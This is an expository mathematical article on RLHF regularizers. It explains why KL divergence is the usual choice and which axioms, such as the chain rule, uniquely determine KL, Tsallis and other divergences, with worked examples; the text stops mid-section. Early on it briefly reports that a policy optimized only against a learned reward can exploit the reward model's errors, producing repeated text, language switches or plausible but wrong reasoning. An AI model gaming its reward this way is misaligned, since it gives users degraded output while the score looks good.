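# Which properties of a fine-tuning objective uniquely determine its regularizer

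## What does the regularizer in a fine-tuning objective do?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its responses. In the basic recipe presented in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers start from a model that can follow instructions, collect human judgments about pairs of responses, fit a reward model to those judgments, and then train the language model to produce responses that earn a high reward. The training objective in the last step normally includes a second term, the regularizer, which lowers the score of a model that drifts too far from a fixed starting point. According to Lambert, most implementations as of 2026 use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of difference between probability distributions, as this term.

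*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists half a dozen alternatives to KL divergence and cites experiments in which some of them worked better. Habit and convenience explain much of KL's popularity. A stronger justification for a regularizer would be a uniqueness theorem, which would list the properties a fine-tuning objective ought to have and prove that only one regularizer gives the objective all of them.

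### From comparisons to an objective

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a response that a rater chose and a response that the rater rejected. The Bradley–Terry model links such choices to a numerical reward r by assuming that a rater prefers response i to response j with probability

exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)).

Dividing by exp(r_i) shows that this probability depends only on the gap r_i − r_j. A gap of 1 means raters choose the better response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Developers fit the reward model by making the observed choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves in one line that adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the probability of any choice. The reward therefore has no natural zero, though it does have a natural unit, since a gap of 1 always means odds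 of e to 1.

Now fix one prompt and number the possible responses. The policy π is the probability distribution over responses that the model gives to the prompt, with π_i the probability of response i. The reference policy, π_ref, is the fixed model against which training measures departures, usually the model as it stood before this step; write ref_i for its probability of response i. Training then aims to maximize

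Σ π_i r_i − β Ω(π),

the expected reward minus a coefficient β > 0 times the regularizer Ω. Treating prompts one at a time loses nothing as long as the policy can be any distribution at all. A real network shares its parameters across prompts and has far too many possible responses to enumerate, so the results below describe the target of training and not where a given run ends up.

Without the regularizer, the objective is the expected reward, a weighted average of the r_i. It cannot exceed the largest r_i, and it equals the largest only when every response with positive probability has that reward. If one response is best, the optimal policy therefore gives it all the probability, however small its lead. This can be harmful if the reward is inexact or if people want more than one answer. The reward model is estimated from a limited set of comparisons, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)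 gives the standard reason for the regularizer: a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer.

### Four ways to measure spread and difference

Shannon entropy, H(π) = −Σ π_i log π_i, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one response has all the probability and reaches log n when n responses are equally likely. Setting Ω = −H gives an entropy bonus, which rewards variety and does not depend on the reference policy.

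KL divergence compares the policy with the reference:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π_i log(π_i / ref_i).

KL(π‖π_ref) is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The order of the arguments matters, and alignment researchers call this direction "reverse KL" and the swapped one, KL(π_ref‖π), "forward KL". Here, plain "KL" means reverse KL. Part of its appeal is that it is easy to estimate. A developer samples responses from the current policy and averages the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, which the models already compute.

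An f-divergence generalizes this. Let t = π_i / ref_i be the factor by which the policy has made a response more or less likely, choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and take

D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ ref_i f(π_i / ref_i).

The function f, called the generator, determines the penalty for each factor. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tabulate the common choices in *Beyond Reverse KL*, as do Wu and colleagues in later work. The last column of the table below follows from the slope of f near t = 0.

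| Divergence | f(t) | f′(t) | Can the optimal policy drop a response that the reference allows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL (reverse) | t log t | log t + 1 | No |
| Forward KL | −log t | −1/t | No |
| Jensen–Shannon | t log t − (t+1) log((t+1)/2) | log(2t/(1+t)) | No |
| KL plus chi-squared | t log t + (t−1)² | log t + 2t − 1 | No |
| Chi-squared | (t−1)²/2 | t − 1 | Yes |
| Total variation | half the distance from t to 1 | −½ below 1, ½ above 1 | Yes |

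Bregman divergences come from a different construction. Take a convex function F of the whole distribution, draw its tangent plane at π_ref, and measure how far F lies above that plane at π:

B_F(π, π_ref) = F(π) − F(π_ref) − Σ ∂_iF(π_ref) (π_i − ref_i),

where ∂_iF is the slope of F in the i-th probability. If F is the negative entropy Σ π_i log π_i, the slopes are log ref_i + 1, and the expression collapses to KL divergence. If F is half the sum of squares, it becomes half the squared Euclidean distance, which prices the difference between two probabilities where an f-divergence prices their ratio. KL belongs to both families.

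### The optimal policy

For an f-divergence, the penalty on response i is ref_i f(π_i/ref_i). Its derivative in π_i is f′(π_i/ref_i), because the two factors of ref_i cancel. Attach a multiplier λ to the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, set the derivative of the whole to zero, and the result is

r_i = β f′(π_i / ref_i) + λ

for every response with positive probability. The left side is what one more unit of probability on response i earns. The right side is what it costs, in penalty and in probability taken from elsewhere. Writing h for the inverse function of f′ turns this into a formula for the policy:

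π_i = ref_i h((r_i − λ)/β),

with λ set so that the total is one. Wu and colleagues state the solution in this form, for references that give every response positive probability and generators whose derivative is undefined at zero. In the table, the generators that satisfy this have a slope that falls to minus infinity near t = 0, so restoring a sliver of probability to a neglected response always pays. The chi-squared generator has slope −1 there, a finite price, and a response with a low enough reward can vanish altogether. For such a response the equation weakens to an inequality, r_i ≤ β f′(0) + λ. Wang and colleagues handle the case by giving each non-negativity constraint a multiplier of its own.

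If f is strictly convex, the optimum is unique whether or not it gives some responses zero probability. If there were two different optima, their midpoint would score higher than either.

For KL, f′(t) = log t + 1, and solving for the policy gives

π_i = ref_i exp(r_i/β) / Z, where Z = Σ ref_j exp(r_j/β).

The policy takes the reference and multiplies each probability by an exponential in the reward. Zhao and Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, both derive it with a multiplier, as above. A second proof avoids calculus. Call the policy just given π_opt, take logarithms, and solve for the reward: r_i = β log(π_opt,i / ref_i) + β log Z. Put this back into the objective and the reference cancels, leaving

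Σ π_i r_i − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_opt).

*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) presents the same algebra. Only the last term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π = π_opt. The identity also shows exactly how far any other policy falls short of the optimum, which the derivative argument does not.

As the coefficient β grows, the policy approaches the reference. When β shrinks to zero, the probability concentrates on the responses with the highest reward, and tied responses share it in their reference proportions. The policy never gives probability to a response that the reference rules out, because the KL penalty would be infinite. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, note that one can therefore restrict the problem to the responses the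 reference allows, though this gives no guarantee about the others.

### One example under several regularizers

For example, three responses might have reference probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and rewards (0, 1, 1), with β = 1. A KL regularizer then gives unnormalized weights of 0.5, 0.3e ≈ 0.815 and 0.2e ≈ 0.544, while an entropy bonus gives 1, e and e. For a chi-squared regularizer, the first-order condition multiplies each reference probability by 1 + r_i − λ. These factors must average to one under the reference policy, so λ is that policy's mean reward, 0.5, and the factors are 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5.

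| Policy | Response 1 (reward 0) | Response 2 (reward 1) | Response 3 (reward 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| KL | 0.269 | 0.439 | 0.292 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.155 | 0.422 | 0.422 |
| Chi-squared | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Half squared Euclidean distance | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Responses 2 and 3 have the same reward, so the regularizer determines their relative probabilities. KL, chi-squared and every other f-divergence with a strictly convex generator keep the reference ratio of 3 to 2, because they multiply the reference probabilities of responses with equal rewards by the same factor. The entropy bonus makes the two probabilities equal. Euclidean distance preserves the gap of 0.1 between them but lets their ratio change.

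Under KL, the optimal policy has an expected reward of 0.731 and a penalty of 0.111, so it scores 0.620. The reference policy scores 0.5, and the difference of 0.120 equals KL(π_ref‖π_opt), as the identity requires.

Without strict convexity, a regularizer can leave several policies tied, as total variation does here. Moving probability from response 1 to either of the others raises both the expected reward and the penalty by the amount moved. At β = 1, the reference and every policy reached by such moves therefore score 0.5, including those that leave response 1 with no probability.

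### KL as an entropy bonus with a shifted reward

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the KL objective splits:

Σ π_i r_i − β KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π_i (r_i + β log ref_i) + β H(π).

A KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a change to the reward, which adds β times each response's log-probability under the reference. *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) interprets the penalty this way. In the example, the shifted rewards are about (−0.693, −0.204, −0.609), and optimizing them with an entropy bonus gives the KL policy. When the reference is uniform, the shift is the same for every response, so the KL objective equals the entropy-regularized one up to a constant, as *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes.

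The same step works for any Bregman divergence. The tangent plane to F at π_ref is linear in π, so it can be absorbed into the expected reward. This shifts each reward by β ∂_iF(π_ref) and leaves −βF(π) as the penalty. An f-divergence generally cannot be split this way, because the reference appears inside f. The identity also implies that an argument for entropy over other measures of spread is not yet an argument for KL over entropy. Such an argument does not settle whether the reference should enter the objective or, if it should, why it should enter through its logarithm.

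The size of β has no meaning on its own either. Dividing the objective by β gives Σ π_i (r_i/β) − Ω(π), which has the same maximizer, so the optimal policy depends on the reward and the coefficient only through r/β, and doubling both leaves it unchanged. This is easy to miss because papers put the coefficient in different places. Wu and colleagues write η for 1/β, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses β for the inverse, as a multiplier on the reward. Normalizing rewards can also obscure the dependence on r/β. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) mentions that developers do this for stability. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying β by that standard deviation.

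### What "uniquely determine" means

Some changes to a regularizer don't affect which policy is optimal, so no theorem about policies can detect them. Ω can be multiplied by a positive factor, because β can absorb it. Ω can also gain a term that does not depend on π, even if the term depends on the prompt or the reference. For f-divergences, adding c(t − 1) to the generator adds c(Σ π_i − Σ ref_i) = 0 to the divergence, so f and f + c(t − 1) give the same regularizer. "Unique" therefore means unique up to a positive factor and terms constant in π. A term linear in π can change the optimal policy, because it shifts the rewards. KL and the entropy bonus differ by such a term, so they count as different regularizers unless the reference is uniform.

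A requirement also has to hold over enough cases to determine the regularizer. In the three-response example, chi-squared with β ≈ 1.082 gives exactly the same policy as KL with β = 1. The example has only two reward levels, so every f-divergence in the table with a strictly convex generator can reach that policy at some β. With rewards (0, 1, 2), no β makes chi-squared match KL with β = 1. KL multiplies the reference probabilities by 0.358, 0.973 and 2.645, which are not evenly spaced. Chi-squared factors would be evenly spaced for these rewards, because they are linear in the reward as long as no response gets zero probability.

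The proposed requirements fall into groups that need different kinds of proof. Some concern only the divergence as a function of two distributions and don't involve the reward. Under the chain rule, for example, the divergence of a two-stage choice must equal the divergence of the first stage plus the expected divergence of the second. Such a requirement can fully determine a formula, but we still need a reason why a training penalty should satisfy a property that suits a measure of information.

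Other requirements concern the map from rewards to policies. Preference matching, for example, requires the trained policy to reproduce the choice shares that the reward implies. Such requirements apply to the model's visible behavior and constrain the regularizer only through its optimal policies, but that is often enough to determine it. Suppose Ω is strictly convex and differentiable, and the optimal policy is known for every reward at a fixed β. At each optimum with no zero probabilities, r_i = β ∂_iΩ(π) + λ, so the rewards determine the partial derivatives of Ω at that policy up to a common constant. Knowing these at every interior policy determines Ω there up to an additive constant. A requirement therefore determines the regularizer if it specifies the whole map, but leaves a family of possible regularizers if it specifies only a feature of the map.

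The remaining requirements concern whether a developer can fit the policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model, as direct preference optimization (DPO) does, and how much harm an error in the reward can do. The answers can depend on the algorithm and the assumed errors as well as on Ω.

### Cauchy's functional equation

Many uniqueness proofs, however different their starting points, arrive at the same equation. Some unknown function g satisfies

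g(x + y) = g(x) g(y)

for all real x and y, and the proof needs g to be an exponential. This is a form of Cauchy's functional equation, and Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) gives a full account of it.

Since g(x) = g(x/2)², g is never negative, and if it were zero at one point it would be zero everywhere. Otherwise L = log g exists and turns the product into a sum, L(x + y) = L(x) + L(y). Adding x to itself n times gives L(nx) = nL(x), and the same reasoning for fractions and negative numbers gives L(q) = qL(1) for every rational q. Extending this to irrational x requires an extra assumption, such as that L is increasing. Then L(x) lies between the values of L at rationals arbitrarily close to x on either side, so L(x) = L(1)x. Therefore g(x) = exp(cx), where c = L(1).

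Continuity at a single point would also be enough, as would measurability, a much weaker condition that every function with an explicit formula satisfies. Without any such assumption the conclusion fails, because the axiom of choice yields additive functions that are not linear, although nobody can write one down. The domain matters less than one might expect. *Loewner positive entrywise functions, and classification of measurable solutions* (2013) treats the equation on general intervals, which is useful when rewards are bounded. When x and y cannot be negative, *The Inferential Design of Entropy and its Application to Quantum Measurements* (2018) records one degenerate solution, with g(0) = 1 and g(x) = 0 for every positive x.

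Wang and colleagues first write the optimal policy for a general f-divergence as ref_i h(r_i/β)/Z, with the normalizer Z outside h, and then rewrite it with λ inside h. The two forms are not equivalent. For chi-squared in the three-response example, the form with Z outside h gives (0.333, 0.400, 0.267), which scores 0.611, while the true optimum (0.25, 0.45, 0.30) scores 0.625.

Assume that f is strictly convex and that f′ takes every real value. Then the forms agree for all rewards and references only if the regularizer is KL divergence, up to a positive factor. Moving λ out of h requires h(s − c) = k(c) h(s) for all s and c, where k(c) does not depend on s. Setting s = 0 gives k(c) = h(−c)/h(0). Then g(s) = h(s)/h(0) satisfies g(s − c) = g(s) g(−c), which is the equation above with y = −c. The assumptions on f make h increasing and defined everywhere, so the extra condition holds and h(s)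 = h(0) exp(as) with a > 0. Inverting h and integrating gives f(t) = (1/a) t log t plus a multiple of t − 1, which generates KL divergence scaled by 1/a.

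## Why does the chain rule force entropy and KL divergence?

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, wanted a number for the uncertainty in a choice among several outcomes. One requirement does most of the work in Shannon's uniqueness theorem, and it concerns choices made in stages. Take three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can pick among them directly, or toss a fair coin to decide between the first outcome and the other two, and then, if necessary, choose between those two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The final probabilities are the same either way, so Shannon required

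H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3).

The second choice is weighted by ½ because it arises half the time. Using Shannon entropy with natural logarithms, the left side is 1.011 and the right side is 0.693 + ½ × 0.637, which is also about 1.011.

In general, suppose a first stage selects branch i with probability a_i, and a second stage then draws from that branch's own distribution P_i. If p is the resulting distribution over final outcomes, the chain rule is

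H(p) = H(a) + Σ a_i H(P_i).

Shannon also assumed that H is continuous and that it grows with the number of equally likely outcomes. Only positive multiples of entropy satisfy all three conditions.

### How few axioms entropy needs

The best-known conditions are the Shannon–Khinchin axioms. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (Korbel, 2026) reviews them and their later variations. The last column of the table shows what each axiom rules out when the others hold.

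| Axiom | Requirement | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Small changes in the probabilities change H only slightly | Irregular functions that no formula describes |
| Maximality | H is largest when all outcomes are equally likely | Negative multiples of entropy |
| Expandability | An extra outcome of probability zero leaves H unchanged | Nothing, since the chain rule implies it |
| Chain rule | As above | Rényi and Tsallis entropies, among many others |

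Dmitry Faddeev found a shorter list of conditions that determine entropy: continuity, symmetry under renumbering, and the chain rule for splitting one outcome in two. *Entropy and Diversity* proves a variant that drops symmetry and uses the general chain rule. Any continuous function I that obeys the general rule equals cH for some real number c, where H is Shannon entropy.

The proof begins with equally likely outcomes. Let U(n) be the value of I on n of them. Drawing one of mn outcomes amounts to drawing one of m groups and then one of its n members, so U(mn) = U(m) + U(n). This does not yet make U a logarithm, because U could still take unrelated values at different primes. Setting one outcome apart from the other n gives a second equation,

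U(n+1) = I(n/(n+1), 1/(n+1)) + (n/(n+1)) U(n).

As n grows, the first term on the right tends to I(1, 0) by continuity. The chain rule gives I(1, 0, 0) as either I(1, 0) or 2I(1, 0), depending on the grouping, so I(1, 0) is zero. A short lemma then shows that U(n+1) − U(n) tends to zero, which leaves multiples of log n as the only possibilities for U(n).

Six equally likely outcomes can be split into groups of three, two and one, which have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. With c = 1, the chain rule gives log 6 = I(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + ½ log 3 + ⅓ log 2, so I(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) is again 1.011. The same argument works for any positive rational probabilities, and continuity extends the result to the remaining distributions.

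Lee proved in 1964 that the continuity assumption can be weakened to measurability if one also assumes symmetry. Some regularity condition is needed, because if f is additive but not linear, −Σ p_i f(log p_i) obeys the chain rule but is not a multiple of entropy.

### The chain rule for two distributions

A penalty for departing from a reference has to compare two distributions. Let the reference select branch i with probability b_i and then draw from S_i, with s the resulting distribution over outcomes. The chain rule for a divergence D is

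D(p‖s) = D(a‖b) + Σ a_i D(P_i‖S_i).

KL divergence satisfies the chain rule because the ratio of final probabilities is a product with one factor per stage, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. In the earlier three-response example, the reference was (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the entropy bonus produced the policy (0.155, 0.422, 0.422). We can split the choice of response into two stages, first between response 1 and the other two, then within the pair. In the first stage, the KL divergence of (0.155, 0.845) from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.261. In the second, the divergence of (0.5, 0.5) from (0.6, 0.4) is 0.0204, but the policy reaches this stage only 84.5% of the time, so it adds 0.017. The total, 0.278, is the KL divergence of the whole policy from the reference.

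Hobson published one of the first uniqueness theorems for this setting in 1969. *An axiomatic characterization of a two-parameter extended relative entropy* (Furuichi, 2008) states the theorem with five conditions. D must be continuous in all the probabilities, unaffected by renumbering the outcomes, and zero when the two distributions agree. It must obey the chain rule for two branches with equally many outcomes. Finally, when D compares a uniform distribution over n outcomes with a uniform distribution over a larger set of n₀ outcomes that contains them, it must increase with n₀ and decrease with n. KL equals log(n₀/n) in this case. Only positive multiples of KL satisfy all five conditions.

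KL divergence itself can violate the continuity condition when the reference's probability for some response approaches zero. Suppose there are two responses, and the policy gives the first a probability of ε while the reference gives it exp(−1/ε). As ε approaches 0, both distributions approach certainty about the second response, so continuity would require their KL divergence to approach 0, but it approaches 1. KL therefore satisfies the condition only if the condition is restricted to references that give every response positive probability.

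### Leinster's proof

Leinster (2017), in *A short characterization of relative entropy*, needs neither continuity nor the fifth condition. Suppose D(p‖s) is a real number whenever s allows every outcome that p uses. Then D is a constant multiple of KL exactly when it satisfies four conditions:

- D is measurable in its second argument.
- Renumbering the outcomes in both distributions does not change D.
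- D(p‖p) = 0 for every p.
- D obeys the chain rule.

Leinster (2017) called this list "three trivial requirements and the chain rule" in *Functional Equations IV*, a blog post about the theorem. Kannappan and Ng had come very close to the same result in 1973, but their proof involved solving an equation in four unknown functions, while Leinster's takes about a page.

It starts with the simplest comparison. One distribution is certain of an outcome, and the other gives that outcome probability α. Write

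L(α) = D((1, 0)‖(α, 1 − α)).

For KL this is −log α. Now let the reference probabilities be (αγ, α(1 − γ), 1 − α), and let the policy be certain of the first outcome. Separating that outcome from the other two in a single step costs L(αγ). Alternatively, separate the first two outcomes from the third, at a cost of L(α), and then pick the first of the pair, at a cost of L(γ). Branches that the policy never enters have weight zero, so neither route costs anything more. The chain rule makes the two totals equal:

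L(αγ) = L(α) + L(γ).

Substituting α = exp(−t) turns this into Cauchy's equation for non-negative t. Measurability then gives L(α) = −c log α for some constant c.

To extend the argument from cases where the policy is certain of the outcome to arbitrary pairs of distributions, Leinster adapts a construction from Baez and Fritz's *A Bayesian Characterization of Relative Entropy* (2014). For now, we assume that every p_i is positive and choose α small enough that αp_i ≤ s_i for every i. Each outcome gets one of two labels, "keep" or "discard". The reference produces outcome i labeled "keep" with probability αp_i, and labeled "discard" with the remaining probability, s_i − αp_i. The policy produces outcome i with probability p_i and always labels it "keep".

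One can evaluate this comparison label first or outcome first. Label first, the policy is certain of "keep", to which the reference gives probability α. Among kept outcomes both distributions equal p, so there is no further cost, and the total is −c log α. Outcome first, the cost is D(p‖s) plus, for each outcome i, the cost of being certain of a label that the reference gives with probability αp_i/s_i. This total is

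D(p‖s) + Σ p_i L(αp_i/s_i) = D(p‖s) − c log α − c KL(p‖s).

Setting the two totals equal gives D(p‖s) = c KL(p‖s). If some outcomes have zero probability under p, we first apply the chain rule once more to separate them from the rest.

The second stage of the three-response example provides a check, with p = (0.5, 0.5), s = (0.6, 0.4), and α = 0.5, which is small enough. With c = 1, the label-first total is log 2 ≈ 0.6931. The outcome-first total is D plus ½ log(0.6/0.25) + ½ log(0.4/0.25), and these two log terms sum to about 0.6727. Equating the totals gives D ≈ 0.0204, as before.

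Fritz, replying to Leinster, could offer no intuition for the construction beyond the fact that it works, but it matches rejection sampling. If we draw outcomes from s and keep outcome i with probability αp_i/s_i, the kept draws follow p. The acceptance rate is α, and the two totals in the proof come from looking at the accept-or-reject decision before or after the outcome.

### What the minor conditions exclude

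Leinster shows that the vanishing condition, D(p‖p) = 0, cannot be dropped, because the cross-entropy −Σ p_i log s_i satisfies the other three conditions. Cross-entropy would be a poor regularizer because it is linear in the policy. It would shift the rewards as a KL penalty does, but it would not spread the policy out. In the three-response example, response 2 has the highest shifted reward and would get all the probability.

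Cross-entropy is one member of a family. Suppose D satisfies the other three conditions, and let E(p) = D(p‖p). Setting the two distributions equal in the chain rule for D shows that E obeys Shannon's chain rule. If E is also measurable, Lee's theorem gives E = bH for some constant b. Then D − bH satisfies all four of Leinster's conditions, so

D(p‖s) = c KL(p‖s) + b H(p).

Cross-entropy has c = b = 1. The entropy bonus, which penalizes −H, has c = 0 and b = −1. The chain rule therefore does not determine whether the regularizer is a KL penalty, an entropy bonus or a mixture of the two. The vanishing condition does, because it requires the regularizer to be zero when the policy is identical to the reference.

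Adding the reference's entropy to the penalty, which gives H(s) − H(p), doesn't get around this because the result violates the chain rule. The new penalty is zero when the distributions agree, and the added term doesn't change any optimal policy. But H(s) splits across branches with the reference's weights b_i, and the chain rule requires the policy's weights a_i.

The other two conditions exclude less. Measurability removes irregular functions such as Σ p_i f(log(p_i/s_i)), where f is additive but not linear. The renumbering condition matters only if a developer wants to penalize some responses more than others with the same probabilities. None of the four conditions determines the sign of c, so to guarantee that c is positive, we must also require the penalty to be non-negative and not zero everywhere.

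### The categorical version

Baez and Fritz state their theorem in category theory, the study of maps and how they compose. Each map in their setting consists of a measurement, which assigns a reading to every state of a system, and a hypothesis, which gives, for every reading, a distribution over the states that could have produced it. Applying the hypothesis to the actual distribution of readings yields a prior over states. They assign to each map the KL divergence of the true distribution over states from this prior, which is the expected information gained by learning the true distribution.

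They then ask which other assignments have the same properties, and find that only multiples of KL do. This version splits the chain rule into two requirements: the values must add when one measurement follows another, and they must average when a coin toss decides which of two measurements to perform. The values must also be zero when the hypothesis is exactly right, and they must be lower semicontinuous, which means that the value at a limit can be lower than the values approaching it but not higher.

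It also allows infinite values, which Leinster's theorem excludes. If c is positive and finite, the value must be infinite whenever an outcome has positive probability under the true distribution but zero probability under the prior. The infinite KL penalty on responses with zero probability under the reference therefore follows from the axioms and needs no separate convention.

Measurability is no longer enough when infinite values are allowed. Baez and Fritz give a counterexample that equals KL when the two distributions allow the same outcomes and is infinite otherwise. It satisfies every condition except lower semicontinuity. As a training penalty, it would have the same optimum as KL for every finite reward, because the optimal policy under KL never drops a response that the reference allows. A more extreme counterexample is zero when the distributions allow the same outcomes and infinite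 otherwise. It would let a policy get arbitrarily close to the maximum reward without penalty, so there would be no optimal policy unless all rewards were equal.

Baez and Fritz originally meant to restate a 1992 theorem by Dénes Petz, but they found a gap in its proof. Petz defined the divergence only for reference distributions without zeros, then used an identity in which zeros can appear. Restricting the identity to cases where the divergence is defined leaves a functional equation without the endpoint values that its published solution needs. Baez and Fritz's proof covers finite sets, and *A categorical characterization of relative entropy on standard Borel spaces* (2017) extends the uniqueness result to these spaces, which include countable sets and the real line. The extension covers language models with no limit on response length, because they have countably many possible responses.

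### Changing the weights changes the answer

The uniqueness results depend on the exact form of the chain rule. Many generalized entropies keep the first three Shannon–Khinchin axioms and alter only the fourth, as Korbel points out. Suyari, in *Generalization of Shannon-Khinchin Axioms to Nonextensive Systems and the Uniqueness Theorem*, changes the weight of each branch from a_i to a_i^q, where q is a positive number other than 1:

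T(p) = T(a) + Σ a_i^q T(P_i).

With continuity, this leaves only

T(p) = (1 − Σ p_i^q) / φ(q),

where φ(q) does not depend on p. Setting φ(q) = q − 1 gives Tsallis entropy, which approaches Shannon entropy as q approaches 1. The physicist Constantino Tsallis introduced it to statistical mechanics in 1988, but *Entropy and Diversity* traces it back to a 1967 paper by Havrda and Charvát.

Suyari's proof resembles Faddeev's. If U(n) is the entropy of n equally likely outcomes, the new rule gives U(mn) = U(n) + n^(1−q) U(m). Swapping m and n and equating the two expressions shows that U(n)/(1 − n^(1−q)) is the same for every n above 1. The proof then extends the result to rational probabilities, and by continuity to all probabilities.

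Leinster shortens this to a few lines and needs no continuity or measurability at all. Assume symmetry, and apply the rule only when the two stages are independent, so that every branch has the same distribution P. Taking the stages in either order must give the same value, and therefore

(Σ a_i^q − 1) T(P) = (Σ P_j^q − 1) T(a).

When q ≠ 1, fixing a = (1/2, 1/2) determines T up to a constant. When q = 1, both brackets are zero, so the equation reduces to 0 = 0. Shannon's case therefore takes more work and needs a regularity condition.

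Ilić, Stanković and Mulalić (2012), in *Comments on "Generalization of Shannon-Khinchin axioms to nonextensive systems"*, found that Suyari's conditions on φ were too strict, because φ needs to be differentiable only at q = 1. For a regularizer with fixed q, φ(q) is a constant that β absorbs, so the correction doesn't matter.

*Axioms and uniqueness theorem for Tsallis entropy* derives the same formula by modifying the definition of conditional entropy. Korbel's rule of this kind averages the branches with weights a_i^q / Σ a_j^q and combines stage values x and y into x + y + (1 − q)xy. Since Σ a_i^q = 1 + (1 − q)T(a), this is Suyari's rule in different notation. Rényi entropy keeps ordinary addition across stages and changes only how the branches are averaged, so either part of the chain rule can be changed without the other.

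The same change works for divergences. Furuichi gives branch i the weight a_i^q b_i^(1−q) and shows that, given continuity and symmetry, the only divergences satisfying this chain rule are multiples of Σ p_i^q s_i^(1−q) − 1. Dividing by q − 1 gives Tsallis relative entropy, an f-divergence with generator (t^q − t)/(q − 1). For q = 2 this is Σ p_i²/s_i − 1, which is twice the chi-squared divergence in the earlier table of generators, so chi-squared also has its own chain rule and uniqueness theorem.

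In the three-response example, the policy chooses response 2 or 3 with probability 0.845, and the reference does so with probability 0.5. KL weights departures from the reference within this pair by 0.845. Chi-squared weights them by 0.845²/0.5 ≈ 1.43, which is more than the weight of 1 they would have if responses 2 and 3 were the only ones available.

Furuichi then considers a rule with two parameters, which also rescales the first stage's term. This rule leads to weighted combinations of two Tsallis relative entropies. Adjusting the rule can produce many divergences, each unique under its own version of the rule.

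### What the rule assumes about a training penalty

In coding theory, the ordinary chain rule describes how the bits needed to send a message add up. *Entropy and Diversity* gives the example of French text, where the average number of bits needed to send an accented letter is the number for the letter plus the expected number for its accent. KL divergence measures the extra bits used by a code designed for the wrong letter frequencies, and these add up in the same way. A penalty on a language model involves no message to send, so there are no bits to count. Shannon thought the uniqueness theorem was inessential even to communication theory, and expected the consequences of the definition of entropy to justify it.

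One reason to want the same rule in training is that it makes both terms of the objective expectations over what the model does. The expected reward averages over branches with the policy's probabilities a_i, and with KL, so does the penalty for later departures. For other values of q, the penalty's branch weights need not sum to one. In the example with q = 2, they sum to about 1.48.

The chain rule can instead weight branches by the reference's probabilities b_i, which gives a different regularizer, forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). Leinster's theorem, with the arguments exchanged, shows that forward KL is unique under that rule. Suppose the reference model refuses a request half the time, while the fine-tuned model refuses it 1% of the time and words its refusals very differently. If the divergence between the two sets of refusals is 3 in either direction, the change of wording adds 0.03 to reverse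 KL and 1.5 to forward KL. Someone who wants refusals to stay recognizable when they occur might prefer the larger penalty. A more cautious developer might want to penalize the worst branch instead of the average, but neither chain rule allows this.

The theorem also requires the chain rule to hold for every possible grouping of outcomes. Generating a response token by token gives one natural order of stages, but Leinster's proof uses an artificial stage, the label "keep" or "discard", that no model has to produce. Accepting the rule only for stages that actually occur therefore does not satisfy the theorem's premise.

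Finally, the chain rule fixes the scale on which departures add up, but another scale can suit another purpose. *Entropy and Diversity* describes a plague that wipes out 90% of a million equally common species. Shannon entropy falls by only 17%, while its exponential falls by 90%, so Leinster recommends the exponential for measuring biodiversity. The exponential of KL, minus 1, could also serve as a regularizer, though it breaks the chain rule. Its derivative with respect to π_i is exp(KL) times that of KL, so its optimal policy still has the form ref_i exp(r_i/β′)/Z, with β′ = β exp(KL) evaluated at the optimum. For any one reward, a developer could reach the same policy by using ordinary KL with the larger coefficient β′. The two penalties differ only when the reward changes, because the exponential version becomes stricter as the optimal policy moves further from the reference.

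## Which divergences remain under weaker requirements?

A developer who finds the chain rule too strict for a training penalty can use weaker requirements instead. Information theorists have studied four: data processing, sufficiency, sum form and additivity. None of them determines a formula alone, but certain pairs leave only a small family of divergences.

### Data processing, sufficiency, sum form and additivity

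In the three-response example, the reference is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and a KL penalty with β = 1 leads to the policy (0.269, 0.439, 0.292). If an observer cannot tell response 2 from response 3, the two merge and the distributions become (0.5, 0.5) and (0.269, 0.731). Data processing requires that the divergence never increase when both distributions undergo the same transformation, which may merge outcomes, relabel them or replace them at random. Half the squared Euclidean distance violates this requirement, because it rises from 0.041 to 0.053 when the two responses merge.

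Merging responses 2 and 3 leaves the KL divergence at 0.111 because the policy multiplies both of their reference probabilities by the same factor, 1.462. Learning which of the two occurred therefore gives no evidence about which model produced it. Sufficiency requires a divergence to keep its value whenever the discarded detail is uninformative in this sense. Data processing implies sufficiency because the merge can be reversed. Splitting the merged response at random in the ratio 3 to 2 restores both distributions, and if neither step can increase the divergence, neither can reduce it. When the detail is informative, data processing allows the divergence to decrease. The entropy bonus makes responses 2 and 3 equally likely, and that policy's KL divergence from the reference falls from 0.278 to 0.261 when they are merged.

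A divergence has sum form if it adds up one term per outcome:

D(p‖s) = Σ δ(p_i, s_i),

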